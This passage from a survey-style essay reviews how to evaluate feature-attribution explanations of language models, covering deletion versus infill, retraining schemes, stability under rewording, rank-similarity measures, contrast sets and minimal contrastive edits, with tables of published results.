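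Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what readers expect an explanation to mean. A reader who learns that "dull" was important expects to find out how the model has learned to treat "dull" as evidence. But if the edited text looks like nothing in the training data, the model hasn't learned from that data how to handle it, and its output depends heavily on the random starting weights, the random seed and the designer's settings. An importance score compares the outputs on the original and edited texts, so it depends on those factors too. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. They make the same argument about sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

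Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure the importance of "dull", the evaluator replaces it with the mask token, so the input is only that token. The classifier never saw the mask token while learning sentiment, so its output there is more or less arbitrary. If it gives "dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative and the mask 0.50, the importance of "dull" is 0.40. With another seed, the mask might get 0.85 and the importance would be 0.05, although both classifiers treat "dull" identically.

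I find no obvious hole in this if the question is what the model learned from its data.

This argument is less persuasive for an auditor who wants to know how a deployed model will behave, because real users also send garbled text, and the model's response to it is part of its behavior even if that response is arbitrary. Hase and colleagues also only suggest the premise about readers and don't support it with a survey.

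They then measured how strange different edits are to a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on two datasets, varying only the random seed. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and used the drop in accuracy to measure strangeness. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On movie sentiment, setting the words' representations to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did, and deleting the words and closing the gap lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

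The fifth way averages the model's predictions over plausible replacement words proposed by a language model. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best way. This casts some doubt on accuracy as a measure of strangeness. If the missing word in "the acting is ___" was "dull", a plausible replacement is "superb". A classifier that then answers "positive" has classified a normal sentence correctly, but its answer counts as an error because the original sentence was negative.

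### Deletion against infill

In a March 2026 study, Basu and Chakraborty test each explanation with two kinds of edit, without changing the model. Deletion removes every word outside the rationale. Infill replaces those words with tokens (words or pieces of words) from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that give the label away. This preserves the text's length but removes most of its content.

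Their score, normalized score retention, is the share of the model's original signal that survives:

NSR = (*s*(edited) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(original) − *s*(empty)).

Here *s* is the model's score for its prediction, and the score for the empty input measures the model's bias when it has no text. For the movie phrase, the empty input scores 0.50. Deletion gives an NSR of (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Infill turns the phrase into something like "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so the NSR is 0.39.

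Basu and Chakraborty then draw 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the rationale, and count how many the rationale beats. In the example, it beats 92% of them under deletion and 68% under infill. An explanation no better than chance would beat about 50% of them. They count anything above 55% as positive evidence and anything above 60% as faithful, but they label the 68% only "weakly faithful", which doesn't fit their scale.

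The random sets improve on raw scores, because removing almost anything can lower a model's confidence. Basu and Chakraborty show this in 120 further comparisons, in which they removed steps from a model's chain of thought. Their verdict on comprehensiveness differed from an ERASER-style one in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the ERASER-style verdict was positive. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on movie sentiment, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

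The main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each of four English datasets. SST-2 has short sentences from movie reviews, IMDB has full-length reviews, and AG News has news items to sort by topic. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Basu and Chakraborty keep the top 20% of tokens according to an attribution based on either attention (the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token) or gradients.

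| Model, task and attribution | Win rate under deletion | Win rate under infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2, attention | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2, SST-2, attention | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB, attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |
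| Qwen, IMDB, attention | 94.9% | 96.3% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, which explanation looks better depends on the edit. Attention is slightly ahead of the gradient under deletion, but under infill it does worse than random tokens and trails the gradient by 41 points.

That result is an outlier. On the same task, attention's win rate changed by between 0.2 and 11.2 points in the other six models. Across the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate than infill in 14 of 21 cases. The gap, deletion minus infill, had a median of 1.7 points and a mean of 4.6, and the mean falls to 2.7 without Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in these figures, but the median is still only 2.4 points when direction is ignored. So the choice between these two edits typically makes little difference to the win rate on short texts.

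On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for both Llamas. Basu and Chakraborty think this is probably because deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text, whereas infill preserves its length.

Switching the edit changed whether attention's win rate was above the 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset (18%). Based on the published win rates, the count would be three with a threshold of 50% and six with a threshold of 60%, so most verdicts stay the same at all three thresholds.

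Deletion and infill also agree on some very bad explanations. In four movie-review examples, Llama-3.1's gradient attribution picked out a word such as "a", ignored adjectives like "gorgeous", and had a 0% win rate under both edits. On e-SNLI, the same model's gradient attribution had high win rates under both, with 97.2% under deletion and 90.1% under infill. Basu and Chakraborty treat such agreement as strong evidence about an explanation.

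Infill doesn't produce natural text either. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is as odd as "gorgeous seductive", and the filter may have missed borrowed words that hint at the label. Some edits are clearly worse, though. On 100 SST-2 sentences, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% under deletion but 12.9% under masking, which replaced the missing words with a token for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty consider masking unsuitable for models of this type and leave it out of their main comparison.

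### Retraining the model on edited inputs

Another way to deal with strange inputs is to train a model on them, as Hooker and colleagues proposed with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes explanations for the whole dataset, removes the features they rank highest, trains a new model from scratch on the edited data, and measures its accuracy. If the explanations found the important features, the new model should do badly. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

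*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROAR uses the wrong standard, because an explanation passes only if it finds every feature that could help with the task, including features that the original model ignored. Suppose an explanation correctly picks out "not good" and "dull", the two phrases that the toy classifier looks for, and the evaluator removes them from every review. A new model can learn to use "tedious" and "boring" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation appears to fail.

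They also identify a problem with the signs of the scores. Some features are informative about both the predicted label and another label, but get negative scores because they point more strongly to the other one. Removing features from the highest score down leaves these in place, and the new model learns from them. In image tests with 90% of the features removed, Cai and colleagues reproduced the odd result that all three attribution methods they tried did worse than random under ROAR.

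Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so that high accuracy now indicates a good explanation. Integrated Gradients scored best on all three small image datasets under this test. But the test still measures a new model's accuracy, not the original's. If an explanation of the toy classifier highlighted "tedious", which the classifier ignores, a new model could learn from that word and the explanation would score well.

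Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from the original model and retraining only its last layer, which turns the earlier layers' outputs into a label. This is also about 100 times faster than full retraining. The test then measures whether the original model's earlier layers can still extract useful information from the kept input features, which is much closer to testing what the original model used.

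Their evidence that the new tests are better is partly circular. Theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they count its wins as evidence for the tests. It did hardly better than random on SwinT, a larger image model, but there they blame the method rather than the tests. They argue plausibly that opposing effects can cancel along the straight path the method uses. A smoothed version that departs from that path did much better.

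### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, object to ROAR for a different reason. If each explanation determines which features are removed from the training data, the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the label. For example, the new model could identify a bird from the bird-shaped hole left in a photograph. F-Fidelity avoids this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and using it to score every explanation. It also removes no more of the input during the test than was masked in training.

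To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. They then correlated that order with the order each test produced, where −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 means an exactly reversed ranking. For one attribution method on small photographs, removing the important features without fine-tuning gave 0.81, so this test mostly ranked noisier explanations as better. ROAR gave 0.99 and F-Fidelity gave −0.60.

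Plain removal already worked on text, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. For an older type of network, the LSTM, plain removal averaged −1.00 on both movie sentiment and yes-or-no questions, while F-Fidelity averaged −0.99 and −1.00. The test was easy because each version had a fifth more noise than the last, and real attribution methods may differ in subtler ways. Still, the result is evidence that deletion does not always ruin a comparison.

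The explanation describes the original model, but F-Fidelity scores it on the fine-tuned copy. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this shows how the explanation would score if the model could handle masked text, when an auditor needs to know about the model in use. A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that fine-tuning changed which words the model relies on.

A developer can remove the mismatch by training the model on masked inputs before deploying it, so that the model being tested is the one people use. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on edited inputs by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets after a similar treatment of RoBERTa.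 An outside auditor can't do this to a model that someone else has already trained.

This training also changes which explanations look good. On SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words that nearly always fixes the prediction. Here are their sufficiency scores in percentage points, along with those of a search that optimizes the score directly:

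| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on edited inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Direct search | −1.65 | 14.16 |

Lower scores are better, so Anchors does better than LIME on the ordinary model and worse on the other. The direct search does best on both. Its negative score on the ordinary model means that the few words it kept made that model more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that subsets that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the inputs are unlike the model's training data.

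### Keeping the same number of words

A comparison can also be unfair because one explanation leaves more of the text in place than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this problem in two existing tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Both use an explanation's importance scores as probabilities. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept, and otherwise its representation is set to zero. In the comprehensiveness test, the same word has a 90% chance of being removed. Both tests then measure how much the model's next-word distribution changes.

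A method that assigns higher scores therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On IMDB reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one attribution method to 80 for random scores. Random scores ranked second of eight on Soft-NS, ahead of six attribution methods.

Huang and Chan's versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score *s* to a power *α*, chosen so that the average chance of staying equals a target *π*:

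(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*α* = *π*, where *m* is the number of words.

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 1.07. With a target of *π* = 0.5, the first method's scores stay the same and the second's become their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so both methods get the same result.

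On IMDB, random scores dropped to last place on π-Soft-NS for both language models that Huang and Chan tested. But on π-Soft-NC, which measures comprehensiveness, random scores still beat several established attribution methods for each model when averaged over five datasets. Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average on that measure, and they acknowledge that its design suits this kind of test better than one that deletes words in order of rank.

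This remedy keeps the original model but changes the explanation. The test now checks only whether the scores can be rescaled into good probabilities for a given amount of text, not whether they are the right size. The edited inputs also remain unnatural, since no real sentence contains a word whose representation is zero.

### How far masking settings can reorder methods

In a test with hard deletions, the amount of text kept can also change which explanation method scores higher. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on German texts and kept 10% of the tokens, the gradient scored 54.5% and attention 47.2%. When they kept half, attention scored 66.6% and the gradient 42.0%. On French texts, both methods stayed between 47% and 51% at every setting, so neither was clearly better.

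The most systematic evidence is from images. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods under common choices of how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalize the scores. The methods were KernelSHAP, plain gradients (which they call Saliency) and LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement, from random noise to blur, had this effect (lower is better):

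| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last to first. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some combination of settings, though by no more than about 4%. But on pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency stayed first even under settings chosen to favor the other methods, although its lead over the runner-up on ImageNet shrank from 3% to 0.6%.

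Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to get a desired result by picking a convenient setting. On a scale where lower is better, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Saliency came last overall, although it had been first on three of the four datasets under the default settings. The ranks varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 for LRP and about 0.3 for the other two, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. The averages also depend on which settings count as reasonable, which the evaluator still has to decide.

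## Rewording that keeps the meaning, sampled or searched for

Rewording should leave the information in an input intact, so evaluators check whether the explanation changes, whereas after deleting a word, which removes information, they check whether the output changes. If "the acting is dull" becomes "the performances are dull" and the model still predicts "negative", the explanation should stay much the same. Researchers call this property stability or robustness.

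Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons for wanting explanations to be robust. An explanation can be valid around an input only if it stays roughly the same for nearby inputs, and anyone who uses it to predict the model's output on similar inputs needs it to hold for those inputs too.

### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local Lipschitz measure, which is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

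*L*(*x*) = max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖.

Here *E*(*x*) is the explanation for the input *x*, and *N*(*x*) is the neighborhood. No set value counts as stable, so the measure serves only to compare methods.

Text has no obvious distance to put in the denominator. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) try several in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. One uses a sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar. Another is the increase in how improbable the text is under a language model. They measure the change in the explanation as (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of word scores, and require the predicted label to be the same for both texts.

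Two simpler measures skip the division. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within the neighborhood, and average sensitivity is the mean change.

The average ratio can be low while the maximum is high. In the toy classifier's review, "not good" and "dull" each have a Shapley value of 0.5, since either is enough for the label "negative". Suppose an evaluator has 20 rewordings, each at a distance of 0.1 from the original. Nineteen keep both phrases, so the scores don't change. The twentieth replaces "dull" with "tedious", which has no effect on the classifier. The label is still "negative", but "not good" now scores 1 and "tedious" scores 0. The absolute changes in the two scores add up to 1, and dividing by the distance gives a ratio of 10. The average over all 20 rewordings is 0.5, and the maximum is 10.

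An evaluator who draws five of the 20 at random has a 75% chance of missing the odd one and reporting a maximum of 0. Random sampling is still a common way to estimate the maximum. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, adds random noise to the input several times and reports the largest resulting change. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports a maximum because one large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings, but a small sample is likely to miss a rare deviation.

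### Sources of rewordings

The simplest edit generator is a list of synonyms. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, first tried WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. This turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes", because "last" can also mean "endure". They switched to word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, but synonym lists built from such vectors also contain errors. An example in Ivankay and colleagues' paper changes "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key".

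A language model can suggest a word that fits the sentence, as in "hit the delete key", but a word that fits can still change the meaning. Atmakuri and colleagues rejected BERT's suggestions because they were often unrelated to the original word. In another of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, a headline about a football team's winning streak changes from "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", yet the sentence encoder gives the two texts a similarity of 0.97.

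Newer language models can rewrite whole passages, though the rewrite may change the label. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. When GPT-5.4 reworded the instructions in three ways, the new labels matched the originals for 84% to 89% of tasks. The remaining cases would be unusable in a stability test, which needs the label to stay the same.

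An adversarial search can take its candidate words from either source, but it looks for the rewording that changes the explanation most:

maximize *d*(*E*(*x*′), *E*(*x*)) over rewordings *x*′,

where *d* is the difference between two explanations. The rewording must get the same predicted label, stay above a set similarity in meaning, and replace no more than a set share of the words. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, also require the words that the explanation ranks highest to stay in the text, since replacing them would change the explanation trivially. In one patient's description of symptoms, their search changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". This moved "joint", from "joint pain", from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the model still predicted peptic ulcers. If a search finds nothing, a damaging rewording may still exist,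 and ruling that out takes a proof covering every allowed substitution.

### How far explanations moved

The earlier *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) compared synonyms found by search with random ones for three attribution methods on five datasets. The searched synonyms lowered the correlation between the old and new word scores considerably more. For one news item, the correlation fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. However, one of the replacements turned "rumsfeld" into "clinton", which changes the meaning.

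Their later study replaced the synonym list with a language model. For most combinations of classifier and attribution method, this raised the overall Lipschitz score, which is higher when explanations are less stable. The score rose by 30% to 50% when a sentence encoder measured the distance between texts, and by 50% to 150% when the distance was the increase in improbability. The result therefore depends on both where the replacement words come from and how distance is measured.

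LIME's explanations also vary even when the text stays the same, because LIME deletes words at random. Burger, Chen and Le measured this noise separately. The table below gives the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, averaged over their three classifiers. They looked at the top five words for movie reviews, three for symptom descriptions, and two for tweets.

| Rewording | Movie reviews | Symptom descriptions | Tweets |
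|---|---|---|---|
| None (LIME's own noise) | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Random synonyms | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| Searched synonyms | 73% | 71% | 73% |

On the two longer kinds of text, random synonyms changed the top words barely more than LIME's own noise did. An evaluator who sampled rewordings there would conclude that they hardly matter, but a search finds a drop of 10 to 12 points. On tweets, which average 11 words, random synonyms did almost as much as the search. They also preserved the meaning less well than the search did, so the edits in the two rows aren't equally mild.

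The type of edit also matters. For each of 872 movie-review sentences, Atmakuri and colleagues searched for edits that would keep RoBERTa's label but substantially change its Integrated Gradients scores. They succeeded for 86.0% of sentences with misspellings, 67.1% with synonyms, 39.5% with changes of word form such as tense, and 32.1% with deletions. But they misspelled the most important words and deleted the least important ones, so some of this difference is due to which words they edited rather than the type of edit.

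*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the sets of words that mattered before and after a trivial change to the prompt. The average overlap was 0.62 for a version of GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, but each model was tested on only ten prompts, so the ranking means little.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method for finding the messages and phrases in a conversation that led a language model to respond unsafely. After each user message was paraphrased, the method's accuracy (an F1 score out of 100) fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for messages, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for phrases. The same paraphrases therefore make the method look fragile at finding messages and fairly robust at finding phrases.

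The largest recent comparison of model families is by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They explained each prediction by occlusion and measured the flip rate, which is how often the most important word changes after an edit. Over 64,800 cases, the flip rate averaged 0.470 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.125 for four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 73% improvement. It depends heavily on the kind of edit:

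| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

When the edits preserve meaning, both families are very stable and differ by less than one percentage point. Almost all of the reported advantage comes from edits that damage the text. That advantage matters to a company whose users make typos, but it isn't evidence about paraphrases. The edits were also sampled, and a search might have found many more flips. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the models' design from that of their size, because the Qwen and Llama models are at least 50 times larger than the other two.

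*Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, also from the business-software company Workday, tests explanations written in words. Researchers made trivial changes to the data behind a recommendation, such as adding stray clicks. Across four models, the consistency of the explanations averaged only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score isn't comparable to a flip rate of 0.02 because the scales differ, and two differently worded explanations can give the same reasons.

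### Comparing two explanations

An evaluator also has to decide how to compare two ranked lists of words. Suppose the list is "dull", "plot", "acting" before the edit and "plot", "dull", "acting" after it. The Jaccard index, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either, is 1 because it ignores order, but only 1/3 of the positions have the same word.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word in each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

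RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) · |*A*\_*d* ∩ *B*\_*d*| / *d*.

*A*\_*d* and *B*\_*d* are the top *d* words of the two lists, and *p* is between 0 and 1, with lower values putting more weight on the highest ranks. In the example, the lists share no words at depth 1 and all of them at depths 2 and 3. Divided by the highest score possible for three words, RBO is 0.43 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.63 at *p* = 0.9.

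Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, studied how much the choice of similarity measure matters. In one example, their search changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's complaint about heartburn. The similarity between LIME's explanations of the two texts was 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another.

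They then ran the search on symptom descriptions in batches of 50, guiding it with a different measure each time. A search succeeded if it lowered the similarity to a chosen threshold. The last column shows the similarities recalculated so that a replaced word and its synonym count as a partial match.

| Measure | Success at 40% | Success at 50% | Success at 60% | At 50%, counting synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
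| Jaccard | 52% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| Kendall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Spearman (total shift in rank) | 58% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 18% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 28% | 0% |

At a threshold of 50%, LIME looks very unstable under Jaccard but quite stable under RBO with *p* = 0.9. Much of the Jaccard result comes from counting the search's own word swaps, such as "puked" for "vomit", as one word lost and another gained. Under the Kendall measure, the search almost always succeeds, because the formula that Burger, Walter and colleagues give counts the positions where the two lists have different words. One new word at the top moves every word below it down a place, and each of those words counts as a mismatch. The researchers attribute much of the measure's sensitivity to LIME's own noise.

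They recommend RBO as a good balance, though someone still has to set *p*. Counting synonyms as matches is also risky when testing faithfulness, because a model may treat "puked" quite differently from "vomit", and counting them as a match could hide the difference.

### When the explanation ought to change

In the toy example, once "tedious" replaces "dull", the classifier's output depends only on "not good", so the new explanation correctly attributes the output entirely to that phrase. A stability test would still count the change against the explanation.

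Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that the problem is general. Edits that people barely notice can change a neural network's prediction, so they can presumably also change how it arrives at the same prediction. Requiring the same label does little to prevent this, because with two possible labels, a model that reasoned completely at random would still give the same label half the time.

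*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found a case of this in a small Llama model. The paper tested five wordings of a counting task, and two of them produced the correct answer, 10. The model's internal state going into a late layer already pointed to 10 with one of these two wordings, but to 8 with the other. A faithful account of how the model reached its answer would therefore have to differ between them.

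A useless explanation can also easily be stable. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out that a meaningless constant explanation has a sensitivity of zero. For the toy classifier, the explanation "The label is always negative" would pass every stability test.

Less extreme methods also trade information for stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2*σ*, where *σ* is the width of the noise it adds to the input. Doubling the width halves this bound, but the explanation then describes a larger neighborhood and may be less accurate close to the input.

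Part of Zhang and colleagues' result could have a similar cause. If a large model gives its label a probability near 1 whichever word is missing, every word scores about zero. When scores tie, their rule picks the leftmost word, which would often be the same before and after an edit. Concerned that very confident models might only appear stable, they kept only the cases where the label didn't change. The gap between the families remained, but this check doesn't rule out ties.

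A common reply to the objection is to require the same output probabilities, not just the same label. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) restricts the neighborhood to inputs with exactly the same output, and *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) does the same. This excludes rewordings that change the model's confidence. But two texts rarely get exactly equal probabilities from a real model, so evaluators must also choose a tolerance. Even exact equality isn't enough, because the toy classifier gives exactly the same output for "dull" and "tedious" and the correct explanation still changes.

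Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two pictures of a bull mastiff that people could hardly tell apart. The model gave them nearly equal probabilities, 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their heat maps were very different. The heat maps came from gradients, and a function can have nearly the same value at two points while its slope differs sharply. Both maps may therefore describe the slope accurately, but neither would be much use for learning what the model generally responds to in such pictures.

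*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tries to separate the model's contribution from the explainer's. It bounds the change in the explanation by *L* · *L*\_*E* · ‖*δ*‖, where *δ* is the edit, *L* is how fast the output can change with the input, and *L*\_*E* is how fast the explanation can change with the output. A large *L* would point to the model and a large *L*\_*E* to the explainer. But the bound implies that the explanation can't change unless the output does. In the toy example, the explanation changes while the output stays the same, so no finite *L*\_*E* fits.

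The clearest evidence against an explainer comes from running it twice on the same text. Neither the model nor the input has changed, so when about 17% of LIME's top words for a movie review differ between runs, the difference comes from LIME. Evaluators can subtract this noise before measuring the effect of a rewording. Any remaining change could still come from either the model or the explainer.

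How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including irrelevant noise that affects the result for one input but not the next. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs the influences that persist across inputs, and may reasonably want an explanation more stable than the model itself.

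Subhash and colleagues recommend maximizing stability only among explanations that are faithful enough. I think this is the right order of priority, but it means a stability score can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The evaluator has to test the explanation of each wording separately, for instance by deleting words from that wording.

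## Small edits that change the answer

Rewordings that don't change a model's answer reveal little about what the answer depends on, so an evaluator needs edits that do change it. Linguists have long used pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that the sound matters. Two influential collections of answer-changing edits for language models were meant to test the models, and researchers later adapted the idea to explanations.

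### Edits written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite movie reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker, for example, changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene in a sports movie, and changed the rating from 3 stars to 8.

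The aim was to stop models from relying on words that merely tend to appear with a label, such as "horror" in bad reviews and "romantic" in good ones. The workers left such words in place while reversing the label, so a model trained on both versions can't learn much from them. An LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews got 79.3% of the original test reviews right but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, not much better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. After training on both versions, the LSTM scored 81.5% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewrites.

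The instruction to make "no unnecessary changes" was loose enough that two workers rewriting the same review often changed different parts of it. The places they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. Smaller edits also aren't always better for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser, larger edits by machine, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than the handmade edits did.

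In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, write contrast sets for ten datasets. One item pairs a photograph of two dogs with a caption saying that two dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the caption false. The formal definition of a contrast set requires each edit to lie within some distance of the original, but Gardner and colleagues chose no distance formula and let the experts judge what counted as small.

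Accuracy fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The largest fall was on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic based on a passage. The model scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the edits, and it got every item right in only 39% of the sets. On the four datasets where the researchers also tested people, human scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, which suggests the edits weren't simply harder.

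### The correct answer and the model's answer

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process so that the edits wouldn't target the quirks of any one model. They describe adversarial examples, which change a model's output but not the correct answer, as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Avoiding those quirks makes sense for testing a model, but an explanation is about what the model does, including its quirks.

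Consider the toy classifier again, which outputs "negative" when a review contains "not good" or "dull". The review is now just "The acting is dull". Here are four edits of it:

| | Classifier's output changes | Classifier's output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label changes | "The acting is superb" | "The acting is never dull" |
| Correct label stays the same | "The acting is tedious" | "The performances are dull" |

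One explanation is that the output is "negative" because the review contains "dull". It correctly implies what the classifier does on all four edits. Another is that the output is "negative" because the review criticizes the acting. This sounds more sensible, but it is wrong about "never dull" and "tedious", so it gets two out of four. If the evaluator scores the explanations against the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs, the false explanation gets four out of four and the true one gets two.

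An evaluator can still test explanations on a contrast set by running the model on each edit and ignoring the correct labels. But most of the edits fall in the top row of the table, so few are like "tedious", where only the model's answer changes. The more accurate the model is, the more edits fall in the top left cell, where both explanations make the same prediction. A contrast set is therefore least useful for exposing a plausible but false explanation when the model is good at the task.

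### Searching for the smallest edit that flips the model

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) searches for edits that change the model's own prediction and offers the edit as the explanation. In one example, a model reads a letter whose writer plans to meet Ann at "the train station", and answers that Ann will travel "by train". When MiCE changes "the train station" to "your home on foot", the answer becomes "on foot".

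The method first trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text to fit a given label. To edit a new text, it blanks out the words with the largest gradients, uses the editor to fill the gaps in 15 ways, and keeps the candidates that most raise the probability of the new label. It tries blanking different shares of the words, up to 55%, to find a small share that works, and stops once the prediction flips.

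MiCE flipped the prediction for all 5,000 movie reviews in the test, 99.2% of newsgroup posts and 91.5% of reading-comprehension questions. The edits averaged 17.3%, 26.1% and 33.1% of the text's length, respectively. These are the smallest edits the search found, and smaller ones may exist. When Ross and colleagues blanked out words at random, the average edit to a movie review grew to 25.7%, and with an editor that had no special training, to 36.0%. The classifier and the reviews were the same each time, so the size of an edit depends partly on how good the search is.

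### Asking a model to edit its own input

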